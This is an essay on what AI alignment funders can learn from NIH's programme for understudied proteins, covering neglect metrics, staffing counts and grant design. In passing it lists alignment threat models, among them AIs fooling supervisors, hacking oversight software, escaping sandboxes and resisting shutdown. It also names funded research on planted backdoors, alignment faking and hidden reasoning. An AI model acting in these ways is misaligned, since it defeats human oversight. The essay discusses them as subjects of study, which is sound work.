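# What alignment funders can take from biomedical programmes for understudied proteins

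## Why funders try to redirect research, in biology and in AI alignment

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Philanthropies, governments and AI companies fund it, and many publish priority lists or requests for proposals, which describe the work a funder wants and invite applications. These funders expect that researchers would otherwise neglect some important problems.

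Funders usually make this bet because of the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to study instead of what matters most. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. An individual scientist has sensible reasons to choose easier topics, since known methods work on them and a publishable result is likely, but this becomes a problem when nearly everyone in a field reasons the same way.

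Biomedical funders have faced this problem with better data than alignment funders have. Human protein-coding genes, which carry the instructions for making proteins, form a finite list, and anyone with a database can count the papers on each. From 2014, the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran a programme to draw scientists toward proteins that few of them studied.

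### Uneven attention to human genes

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on human genes to find out why some are studied more than others. Much of the difference comes from which genes were studied first. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 account for 49% of the 2015 literature. Even among close relatives in one gene family, the gene reported first tends to have more papers than the second. The inequality in attention between genes has held steady since 2000.

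More surprisingly, a gene's own features help predict how much it has been studied. The team gathered 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, none of them about scientists or their grants, and fitted a statistical model to predict how many papers each gene had. When they tested the model on genes not used to fit it, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. A model with only the 15 most useful features reached 0.61. Those 15 include the abundance of a gene's products in various tissues, the length of the gene, the electrical charge of the protein and the gene's sensitivity to mutation. Biologists had already suspected that all of them affect how easily traditional methods can handle a gene. Adding the number of papers on the matching genes of other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation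 to 0.87.

The team left out about a third of named genes because they lacked data on at least one feature. Those genes also tended to have fewer papers, so the result underrepresents the least-studied genes.

Genes that are easy to study can also be important. A gene that tolerates mutation badly is probably doing something the body needs, so some of the 15 features may track importance as well as convenience. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as harm when the gene stops working or a statistical link to a human trait. The gap in attention was 13-fold. So scientists do favour important genes, but they concentrate on the familiar ones much more than these measures of importance would justify.

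The modelling approach that predicted papers also predicted NIH spending on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features that describe known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and using the disease links alone gave 0.43. These are weak results for the disease links, since they are partly a product of past study, which should have made them better predictors of spending.

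NIH already had grants for exploratory research that required no preliminary data, along with grants for innovative work and for training. The research funded by all of these grants showed the same imbalance as research in general, where 5% of genes account for half the publications. Encouraging novelty in general had evidently not been enough to draw researchers away from the popular genes. This explains why a funder would try naming the neglected genes, though it doesn't show that doing so would work.

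### The Illuminating the Druggable Genome programme

*Far away from the lamppost* (Oprea, Jan and colleagues, 2018), written by the people who ran the biomedical programme, describes a "catch 22" in which funders often back research on genes that scientists already know enough about to form specific hypotheses. Proteins without a literature therefore don't get the grants that would produce one. The paper was a reply to Stoeger's and a defence of the programme, so it is hardly neutral, but the two groups largely agree on why neglect persists.

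NIH's remedy was Illuminating the Druggable Genome, a programme of target illumination, meaning funding to produce the first knowledge and tools for proteins that few people study. "Druggable" proteins are those that a medicine could plausibly act on. The NIH Common Fund, which launched the programme in 2014, cites an estimate that there are as many as 4,000 of them and says approved drugs target only 5 to 10 percent.

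The programme concentrated its laboratory work on three families of proteins. Ion channels let charged particles cross the cell membrane, G-protein-coupled receptors pass signals from outside the cell to the inside, and protein kinases switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate to them. NIH picked these families because each contained understudied members whose better-known relatives were already drug targets, so a discovery about an understudied member had a fair chance of being medically useful. This choice served as a crude importance screen, a test of whether solving a neglected problem would matter.

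A three-year pilot phase came first. It produced Pharos, a public website that brings together what is known about each protein, and it developed methods for studying neglected proteins in bulk. The second phase, which NIH approved in 2017, had five working parts:

| Part | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Knowledge Management Center | To collect existing information on all human proteins and publish it through Pharos |
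| Data and Resource Generation Centers (three) | To carry out experiments on the neglected proteins and make research materials for them |
| Resource Dissemination and Outreach Center | To get the data and materials to laboratories outside the programme |
| Cutting Edge Informatics Tools awards | To build software that analyses the data and ranks proteins for deeper study |
| Small pilot grants | To pay outside investigators to work on the listed proteins |

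According to the NIH Common Fund's retrospective, *The Illuminating the Druggable Genome program developed resources*, the knowledge database drew on more than 80 sources. It sorted proteins into four levels, from existing drug targets down to the largely unexplored. The data and resource centres had a list of understudied proteins to work through. The IDG Consortium, the teams that carried out the programme, says their methods included compound screening, antibody development and profiling gene expression in mice. By NIH's count, the programme made materials or data for more than 100 understudied proteins. The small grants began later, in the autumn of 2019.

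An outreach centre can be more than an administrative extra, because researchers can't use a tool to study a neglected protein if they don't know the tool exists. According to Oprea and colleagues, some public programmes had been making reagents and experimental resources for over a decade, and were producing them faster than researchers could learn of them.

NIH has since closed the programme and keeps its web pages as an archive.

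### Alignment research as a funded field

Nobody has an exact count of alignment researchers. Most published figures cover technical AI safety, a broader category that also includes testing models for dangerous capabilities and defending them against misuse. An estimate from September 2025 put the number at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, one person's full-time work for a year), up from about 300 in 2022. It came from listing some 70 organisations and estimating the staff of each, so it misses people who do relevant work in ordinary university departments. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* gives a total of 1,250 safety researchers worldwide for the same year, and estimates that there is at most one for every 300 AI researchers and engineers.

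More recent figures are less precise. In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams below 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and below 1% at one of them. These figures differ by a factor of two or more, mostly because of whom they include. The order of magnitude matters more to a funder. The field has hundreds or perhaps a couple of thousand people, so a single large grant can visibly change what gets done.

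Funding has grown much faster than any of these headcounts. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and supporting people), and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The organisation's stated aim is progress on the "most important and neglected problems", which is close to what NIH wanted for proteins.

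Other philanthropies are growing too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a public grantmaking platform, lists 13 funders whose expected giving totals roughly $1.85 billion for 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Some of that money is counted twice, because funders give to one another, and a good part of it goes to policy and training. Even with a generous deduction for both, the total is large for so few researchers.

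Governments and companies often pay jointly. The main example is the Alignment Project, a fund set up in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time" at the launch, the UK government reported. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading companies. Individual grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and could come with computing power and expert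 advice. The project is now closed to applications, and the UK AI Security Institute's page for *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers. An outside funder's list cannot redirect them the way an NIH funding call can redirect a university laboratory. The funder would have to hire them away.

### The charge that alignment researchers avoid the hard problems

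John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the best-known statement of the charge in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He holds that most people in AI safety choose problems because they are easy, and that funding helps select for this. He imagines two newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. Bob takes on an easier one and has small but tangible results, so funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has results, but it is very hard to measure whether those results matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner had complained in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that very little research addressed the core difficulties. In *PSA* (2026), Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett made the milder point that few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but took no position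 on whether this was a mistake.

Others reply that tractable empirical work is the right place to begin. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. A long response to *PSA* counted "a few hundred" people in direct alignment work and argued that many techniques from work on existing systems will probably stay important as AI grows more powerful. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak (2026) gives this side some support, writing that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, though the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Another participant in the discussion of *PSA* objected that nobody can learn by trial and error from a system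 whose first serious failure kills everyone.

Wentworth offers a plausible mechanism for streetlighting, but he mostly takes its extent as given and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The alignment debate has no equivalent of Stoeger's data. Biologists can look up how many papers a gene has, and they have at least rough independent signs of its importance. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems are central, and so about which work counts as streetlighting.

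Funders have not waited for them to agree. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that Irving now leads. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it will pursue alignment theory and rigorous experiments, with AI doing part of the work; $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. This grant aims to redirect research by building one large institution, while NIH spread its effort more widely. It used four methods that an alignment funder could adopt separately or together: a measure of neglect, a published list of eligible topics with criteria for reviewing applications, shared tools that make a neglected topic easier to start working on, and money meant to move people onto it.

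## Measuring how neglected a problem is

A funder who wants to move researchers onto neglected problems first has to identify them. NIH could do this for proteins largely by computer. Alignment has no measure as good, but several people have counted its researchers or papers, or surveyed its experts, and their results give a fair idea of how far the biological method would apply to alignment.

### The Target Development Levels

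The biological measure of neglect is the Target Development Level, which sorts every human protein into one of four levels by how much scientists know about it and whether drugs act on it. *Unexplored therapeutic opportunities in the human genome* (Oprea, Bologa and colleagues, 2018) sets out the test for each level. A protein is assigned the first level in the table whose test it passes.

| Level | Test | Proteins in 2018 |
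|---|---|---|
| Tclin | At least one approved drug works by acting on the protein | 601 |
| Tchem | At least one small molecule acts on the protein at a low enough concentration | 1,402 |
| Tbio | Scientists have a minimum of biological knowledge about the protein | 11,086 |
| Tdark | The protein fails all the other tests | 7,031 |

The highest concentration that qualifies for Tchem depends on the protein family. It is 30 nanomolar for kinases, 100 for G-protein-coupled receptors, 1,000 for most other families and 10,000 for ion channels. The team chose each cut-off so that about 90% of the known activity values for drugs acting on that family would pass.

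For a funder interested in neglect, the line between Tbio and Tdark matters more. A protein gets over it if any one of these is true:

- OMIM, a catalogue of inherited diseases, links it to a disease that a single gene can cause.
- Experiments support at least one of its most specific entries in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do.
- It meets two of three numerical conditions: a publication score above 5, at least three "Gene RIFs" (short notes that tie a gene to a paper about its function), and at least 50 commercial antibodies, which laboratories use to detect proteins.

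All remaining proteins whose sequences a curator has checked in UniProt, the standard protein database, are classed as dark. A dark protein can therefore meet one of the numerical conditions, but no more than one. For example, it might have a publication score of 20, two notes and 40 antibodies. Some proteins are classed as dark even though there is evidence about which tissues contain them, or a statistical link to a disease.

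Text-mining software calculates the publication score by scanning abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for the names of genes and proteins. Each abstract counts as one paper, divided among the proteins it mentions. If the shares are equal, an abstract that names four proteins adds 0.25 to each protein's score, and one that names 20 adds 0.05. A protein that appeared only in abstracts naming 20 proteins would need more than 100 of them to score above five. If every mention counted as a whole paper, a few large screening experiments could make hundreds of proteins look well studied when nobody had looked closely at any of them.

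Thresholds like these are somewhat arbitrary, so Oprea and colleagues compared the levels with patents, NIH's standard research grants, the number of Gene Ontology annotations and a score that combines 110 data sources. Dark proteins ranked lowest on all four. The Gene Ontology comparison is weak evidence because those annotations also help to decide the level, but patents and grants are not used in the definitions. The differences between levels were statistically clear except between Tchem and Tclin.

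Only Tclin requires people to read papers and drug labels. Software assigns the other levels and recalculates them as new data arrive. *TCRD and Pharos 2021* (Sheils, Mathias and colleagues, 2020) reports that the dark share had fallen to about 31% by late 2020, from 35% in the 2018 count. It treats the shrinking dark category as a sign of growing knowledge, which is reasonable. But the five-paper threshold is fixed while the literature keeps growing, so a protein can leave the dark level even if its share of scientists' attention stays the same. That would fit the steady inequality that Stoeger and colleagues found. A funder that wants to know whether it has redirected any researchers should track each protein's share of attention as well as its level.

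The method works because biologists agree on what they are counting. UniProt has an entry for each protein whether or not anyone has studied it, so proteins with a count of zero still show up. Genes also have standard names, which authors need to use so that other scientists can understand them, and software can use these names to match papers to proteins.

These measures don't show which proteins are worth studying. Of the 421 olfactory receptors, which detect smells, 413 are dark. Among the other G-protein-coupled receptors, the kinases and the ion channels combined, only 118 of 1,395 are dark. A funder that chose proteins by darkness alone would pay for a lot of research on smell, which is one reason a grant programme also needs a rule about which proteins are eligible. Pharos, the programme's public website, treats importance separately by plotting, for each disease, how few papers there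 are on a protein against how strongly the evidence links it to that disease.

### Counting alignment agendas, papers and people

Alignment's closest equivalent to Pharos is the annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety* from Arb Research. The 2025 edition sorts the field into about 70 research agendas, which are clusters of work that share a method or an aim. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team collected some 3,300 links to papers and posts, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025. They used a language model to discard irrelevant links, then reviewed the rest by hand and kept between 700 and 800. They spent about two hours on each entry and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

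The review estimates how many people are involved in some agendas. Arb Research puts unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, at 10 to 50 full-time equivalents. It puts iterative alignment, which repeatedly adjusts a model in response to its outputs, at more than 500 "in some sense".

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of about 600 FTEs for all technical AI safety in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025). That total includes 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Arb Research evidently counts the much larger company teams that train models to behave well before release, and McAleese mostly does not. Either choice is defensible, but a funder has to make one before calling any area neglected, and whether iterative alignment counts as neglected depends on that choice.

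Small agendas have a similar problem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) listed one theoretical agenda at 1 to 10 FTEs. In the comments, the researcher responsible for it said he would put the figure at 2. He also rejected the reviewers' label for the problem his work might help to solve.

Papers are easier to count than people. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret, and 33 for reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. It lists 4 for mild optimisation, the attempt to build AI that settles for a good enough result. A paper can appear under more than one agenda and counts in full each time, which can inflate the totals. The protein scores avoid this by dividing the credit for a paper among proteins.

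A count by problem comes closer to what NIH did. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, matches the review's agendas to 13 core problems from a 2023 list by alignment researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training misgeneralise in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
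| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| AI systems with very different goals will all seek power and resources | 8 |
| An AI in a sealed environment might get out | 8 |
| AI systems have reasons to resist correction and shutdown (the problem of corrigibility) | 6 |
| Any decisive use of AI to prevent catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
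| Humans cannot bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself take dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Plans for preventing catastrophe may be too complex for humans to check | 0 |

The counts add up to 128 because an agenda can have several labels. The three most popular problems account for 79 of those labels.

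Corrigibility has a fifth as many agendas as misgeneralisation, but it doesn't necessarily get a fifth of the effort, because an agenda with two people counts as much here as one with 500. The labels are also the team's "best guess" about what each agenda would affect if it succeeded, and another team could easily guess differently. For instance, research on how an AI might fool its supervisors surely has some bearing on whether humans could check a very complex plan, so the zero in the last row may be partly due to how the team chose its labels.

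The zero is still informative. It appears only because Dalrymple wrote the problem down before anyone searched for papers on it, much as UniProt lists proteins that nobody has studied. The 70 agendas come mainly from published work, and a list drawn from published work can't include a problem with no papers.

### Asking experts to rate research areas

A funder can ask people who know the field instead of counting. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, a category broader than alignment, and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Only 53 did, giving 546 assessments, or about five per area.

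Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the average scores for the two statements to get what they call promise, which has a maximum of 25.

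Very few people decided the top of the ranking. Forecasting the new abilities of larger models came first, with a score of 21.25. Three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and four rated its tractability. If one of those three had given it a 3 instead, its score would have been 18.4 and it would have come sixth. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second, also with three raters. Monitoring AI agents, in fourth place, had nine raters, and the search for hidden capabilities, in sixth, had 16, so their positions are somewhat firmer. Averages can also hide disagreement, which was greatest among the 12 people who rated the design of verifiable AI architectures.

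The team left out every area with two or fewer ratings on either question, which removed 29 of the 105 areas. This is statistically sensible, but it can drop an area from the ranking because the area is neglected. The team mainly invited people whose papers it had chosen as examples of each area, so an area in which hardly anyone publishes will tend to have few potential raters.

However, the areas that dropped out were not necessarily those with the fewest researchers. They include all six on fairness, which is a busy academic field, everything on accountability, ethics and privacy, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. O'Brien and colleagues say that their outreach was roughly balanced across categories but the responses were not, even after they invited 45 more experts for the underrepresented ones. The survey has no staffing figures, so it can't show whether an area has no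 researchers or has researchers who didn't reply.

Its definitions also favour work that can show measurable progress with two years and $10 million, which will rarely be enough for theory or large security projects. Access control, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. The team acknowledges this and lists such areas separately for funders with more money or patience.

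### Scoring neglect directly

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) scored ten areas for neglect, giving each a mark out of ten for 2015 and 2020 and a forecast for 2030. Neither the *Shallow review* nor the survey gives such scores. Critch calls his "entirely subjective". He defines neglect as how little technical progress an area has made compared with what he thinks it needs, so an area with many researchers could still score highly.

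Critch expected neglect to fall in all ten areas by 2030, though by very different amounts. Enough time has passed to roughly check a few of his forecasts against later counts.

He scored preference learning, in which an AI learns what people want from their choices, at 1 in 2020 and 0 in 2030, because advertisers and technology companies would pay for it anyway. This looks right, since training on human preferences is a large part of iterative alignment, the agenda that more than 500 people work on and most of the industry supports.

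Critch forecast that the neglect score for interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, would drop from 6 to 2, because he thought companies would need it for their own development work. The groups that McAleese files under interpretability had about 122 FTEs in 2025. The largest is Anthropic, whose whole staff he counts there. The field has therefore gained people, but it is less clear how much progress they have made. The *Shallow review* lists a report in which a Google DeepMind team describes negative results for sparse autoencoders, the usual tool of sparse coding, and its decision to make them a lower priority.

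Critch forecast that the neglect score for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, would fall from 8 to 7. He estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, was responsible for about half of all progress in the area. McAleese lists the institute's technical research as having closed in 2024, which leaves three groups with a total of 8 full-time-equivalent staff. The area has stayed very neglected, as Critch predicted, but the slight improvement he expected seems not to have happened.

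His scores also depend on how he defined neglect. He gave human-robot interaction 5, 4 and 3 for the three dates because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move into it. He wrote that the scores would have been 4, 3 and 2 for a reader who wanted to find a small field and have a large influence on it.

Critch judged neglect separately from helpfulness, and many alignment researchers would disagree with him about helpfulness. He gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and argued that progress in alignment generally speeds up the deployment of powerful AI and leaves less time for treaties to govern it. A funder could accept his view of which areas are neglected and still disagree about which ones to fund.

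### Promise divided by people

People who compare problems for a living, especially in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, usually do it by multiplying three quantities:

- **Importance** is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem that 1% more people would solve.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage that one extra person adds to the workforce. With n people already at work, it is 100 ÷ n.

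The percentages cancel, and the product is the good that one extra person does.

The same result follows from an assumption about diminishing returns. Let P stand for an area's promise, which is its importance multiplied by its tractability, and suppose that n people produce a total value of

V(n) = P × ln(n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the workforce then adds the same amount, about 0.69 × P, whether the area grows from 10 people to 20 or from 100 to 200. The value of one more person is the slope of this curve:

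dV/dn = P ÷ n.

So marginal value is promise divided by people.

In an invented example, area A has a promise of 20 and 100 people, so one more person there is worth 0.20. Area B has a promise of 12 and 10 people, so one more is worth 1.20. A funder should prefer B, where an extra person is worth six times as much. But if 60 researchers at AI companies also work on B and have published nothing about it, B really has 70 people. One more is then worth 0.17, and A becomes the better choice. With 50 unseen researchers, the two areas would be level.

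Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave the area that includes unlearning a promise score of 9. If that score fits unlearning itself, and between 10 and 50 people work on it, the value of one more person is between 0.18 and 0.90. Uncertainty about the headcount alone produces this fivefold range, while the highest promise score in the whole survey is only about 4.6 times the lowest. The headcount therefore affects the estimate most, but it is the input that nobody has measured well.

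The survey's scores don't fit the formula exactly either. Its tractability question was about what an *additional* $10 million would achieve. Respondents who thought an area was already crowded would presumably have scored it lower for that reason, so dividing by the number of people would penalise crowding twice. Agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 also isn't really a quantity that can be multiplied. A funder could avoid both problems by asking a different question, such as what share of the problem would be solved by doubling the current workforce.

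Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for a field of moderate size but a poor one for a tiny field. If nobody works in the field yet, the formula gives the first person infinite value. An isolated researcher may also gain a lot from a few colleagues who can check the work, in which case the fourth person could add more than the second. And the formula doesn't account for why an area is empty, though sometimes there is a good reason.

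### Where the measure breaks, and the data that would repair it

Alignment problems have no agreed list like the one for proteins. Arb Research lists about 70 agendas, while O'Brien's team lists 105 areas, to which respondents proposed adding 16. Critch scored ten areas in the same year that he and David Krueger published a report on 29 research directions, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020). Another list, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), probably leans toward the areas its author knows best, as the author warns.

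Alignment researchers are unlikely to agree on one list of problems soon, but a funder could have several people sort the same few hundred papers using different lists, then trust only the gaps that appear in most of them. A list with permanent identifiers and a public record of every change would at least let funders compare one year with the next.

The list cannot currently be compared across years. *Methodology* describes many local changes to the list for 2025, "esp. splitting up and merging agendas". The number of links rose from about 300 to about 800 in a year, partly because the field grew and partly because the team looked harder.

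Splitting an area confuses the record and also makes the work look more neglected. If someone divides area A from the example into two halves with 50 people each, experts will probably give each half about the same marks as the whole, because a scale from 1 to 5 can't express that half an area does half as much good. Each half would then have a promise of 20, and the value of one more person would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, even though the work is the same. Researchers could therefore make their work look neglected just by describing it narrowly.

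Having experts divide 100 points among all the areas would prevent this. The two halves of A would share A's points, so the value of an extra person would not change.

The missing data on unpublished company work are the companies' own staff numbers. Arb Research uses only public information and says its figures are therefore off by "some additional unknown factor". Companies might not want to publish who works on what, but they could report it in confidence to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which would release only totals for each area. Broad ranges would often be enough. In the example, a funder needs to know only whether B has more or fewer than 50 hidden researchers.

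Headcount may also become a worse measure of effort as AI systems do more of the research. Arb Research already labels its figures for the size of company safety teams "Not counting the AIs". Spending on computing power for each area would be a useful second measure.

McAleese's total leaves out the many people in neighbouring fields who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, which is a different kind of undercount. One can allow for this by counting each outside researcher as a fraction of a person. If 200 people in a neighbouring field do work that is a tenth as useful to area B, they add the equivalent of 20 people to the 10 already in B, and the value of one more person falls from 1.20 to 0.40. If their work is half as useful, it falls to 0.11, which is below the value for area A.

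That fraction is very uncertain. Some researchers think that people who aren't aiming at alignment will contribute little to its central problems, while others expect general progress in machine learning to help a lot. A funder could get some evidence by randomly sampling papers from the neighbouring field and asking alignment researchers which they have used or would use.

The bias toward problems that researchers can already write papers on is probably the hardest to remove. Arb Research tries to include early and unclear work but says it mostly fails. Expert surveys have the same bias if they recruit authors. Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's essay who gives up on a hard problem, would not appear in any of these counts.

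Funders could find researchers who abandoned a problem without publishing more easily than people reviewing the literature can, because funders read unpublished applications and final reports. They could record which problems applicants proposed to work on, which they gave up and how many months they had spent. Funders could then distinguish a problem that no one has tried from one that ten people have tried and abandoned, even though neither has any published papers.

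## Calls for proposals and how applications are scored

Once funders have decided what is neglected, they usually publish a call for proposals to get researchers to apply. NIH made most of the difficult choices before anyone applied, by naming the proteins. Alignment funders publish much less specific lists and leave more of the choices to the people who read the applications.

### The NIH small grants

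In April 2022, NIH published *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied G Protein-Coupled Receptors, Ion Channels, and Protein Kinases* (RFA-RM-22-024), the last of the programme's five calls for small grants. Each grant lasted one year, couldn't be renewed, and provided up to $100,000 in direct costs, which exclude the university's overheads. NIH hoped recipients would produce enough early data to apply for a standard research grant or to start looking for a drug.

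NIH would pay only for work on proteins that it named. There were about 130 kinases, just over 60 ion channels and nearly 120 G-protein-coupled receptors, which together make up less than 2% of human proteins. To get onto the list, a protein had to meet at least two of these conditions:

- It had a publication score below 50.
- It had little or no NIH funding.
- The programme had already made research materials for studying it.

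The publication score also helps define the Target Development Levels, but the threshold there is 5, so NIH was not looking only for dark proteins. It couldn't have filled the list with them anyway, because the 2018 count found only 118 in these families, excluding the smell receptors.

The condition about research materials is unrelated to neglect. A protein with a publication score of 200 could still qualify if NIH had spent little on it and the programme had made materials for it. In effect, NIH accepted proteins that looked neglected in both papers and funding, and those that looked neglected in only one but were easy to start working on. This makes sense for a one-year grant, because a laboratory that first had to make its own antibodies might have little time left to use them.

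Applicants also had to explain why they chose their protein, and its presence on the list did not count as a reason. They could base the explanation on published papers, public databases or their own experiments. NIH did not require preliminary data, which removes part of the "catch 22" that Oprea and colleagues complained about. But applicants still had to convince reviewers that the work was feasible, which was surely easier with early results.

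Other rules kept applicants from returning to well-studied proteins, which could appear only as controls. Most of the proposed work had to be on listed proteins. NIH also refused to consider projects on taste or smell that would not help explain disease, even though the list includes more than 20 taste receptors. NIH evidently thought these receptors might matter for some other reason, so it listed them but excluded the most obvious way of studying them. An alignment funder could likewise list a topic but exclude the kinds of work on it that don't seem useful.

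NIH updated the list between rounds, and applicants from 2021 could resubmit even if their protein was no longer on it. Alignment priorities can change a lot in a year, so applicants to an alignment funder would probably need this protection more than biologists do.

### How NIH chose among the applications

Reviewers gave each application a separate score on five standard criteria. NIH added questions of its own to two of them.

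| Criterion | What reviewers judged | What NIH added for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Whether the problem is important and what would change if the project succeeded | Whether the project would clarify what the protein does in models relevant to human conditions, whether it would address a critical barrier to understanding the protein, and whether the hypothesis justified the choice of protein |
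| Investigators | Whether the researchers have suitable experience, training and achievements | Nothing |
| Innovation | Whether the ideas or methods are new | Nothing |
| Approach | Whether the methods are sound and the plan allows for problems | Whether the results would support a larger grant or a drug discovery project, and whether applicants explained why they did or did not use the programme's resources |
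| Environment | Whether the institution offers enough support and equipment | Nothing |

Reviewers then gave an overall score for how likely the project was to have a lasting and powerful influence on its field. A project did not have to be strong on every criterion to score well. For instance, one that used only established methods could still do well if the field needed the result.

NIH had already dealt with neglect in the list, so none of these criteria concerns it. This is probably the best feature of the design. In an open competition, a proposal about an obscure protein competes with proposals about famous ones, and reviewers can easily find the famous proteins more significant. Here every proposal was about a listed protein, so that preference could do less damage, though it could still favour the best-known proteins on the list.

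After peer review, an advisory council reviewed the recommended applications again. In making the final decisions, NIH also took account of the available money, the programme's priorities, and whether a project would add to the range of approaches to understudied proteins. It favoured projects that used the programme's own materials and data. Every applicant had to include a statement about these resources, and an application without one became a low priority.

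NIH gave this credit because it wanted the small grants to show that the programme's tools were useful. But the credit also creates a mild streetlight effect by steering applicants toward proteins for which the programme has made tools.

IDG's award list shows 98 grants over five rounds (16, 17, 24, 20 and 21). For the 2022 call, NIH planned to make 10 to 12 awards from about $2 million but made nearly twice as many. If every round had the same $100,000 limit per grant, the 98 grants cost at most $9.8 million before overheads.

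The programme has closed, but NIH still uses this kind of grant. *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied Proteins Associated with Rare Diseases* (2024) has three application dates a year and runs until November 2027. The amount and duration are the same, and NIH again doesn't require preliminary data. The protein list is more than twice as long and covers seven groups instead of three, including enzymes and the transporters that move substances across membranes.

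In 2022, NIH mostly left it to applicants to connect a protein to human health. The main change is that every listed protein must now have a known association with a rare disease, which in the United States means one that affects fewer than 200,000 people. NIH also won't review an application unless such a disease is the main context of the project.

Requiring only a link to a rare disease would leave thousands of candidates. According to NIH, Pharos links more than 6,000 proteins to rare diseases, and over 80% of them are extremely understudied. NIH narrowed the pool by also requiring that the protein belong to a family that drugs can plausibly act on.

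### How alignment funders choose their topics

An alignment funder can't sort problems by publication score, so it relies on the judgement of its staff and advisers. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), its staff expected to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 research areas they had chosen with technical advisers. They starred eight areas as favourites and marked three others as having a high bar.

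Four of the favourites stress-test safety measures. They include looking for inputs that make an AI agent do what its developers clearly tried to prevent, and planting hidden behaviour in a model to see whether standard safety training removes it. Two concern deception, one by models that pretend during training to share their developers' aims and the other by models whose written reasoning carries a hidden meaning. The remaining two use knowledge of a model's internal workings, either for practical tasks or to estimate how often the model will do something very rare.

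Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals on new model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid these three.

The advice is a little surprising, because one of Open Philanthropy's two stated motivations was to find safety techniques that still work when AI is far more capable than humans. It doubted that any existing technique would, and thought the problem would take fundamental research. It didn't explain the high bar, but the most likely reason is that radically new agendas are hard to assess in advance and many such proposals are poor. If so, the caution is understandable, but it disadvantages people like Wentworth's Alice, who choose the hard problem and have little to show for it. Open Philanthropy did include some fundamental work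 elsewhere in the list, such as theory on why models generalise well or badly.

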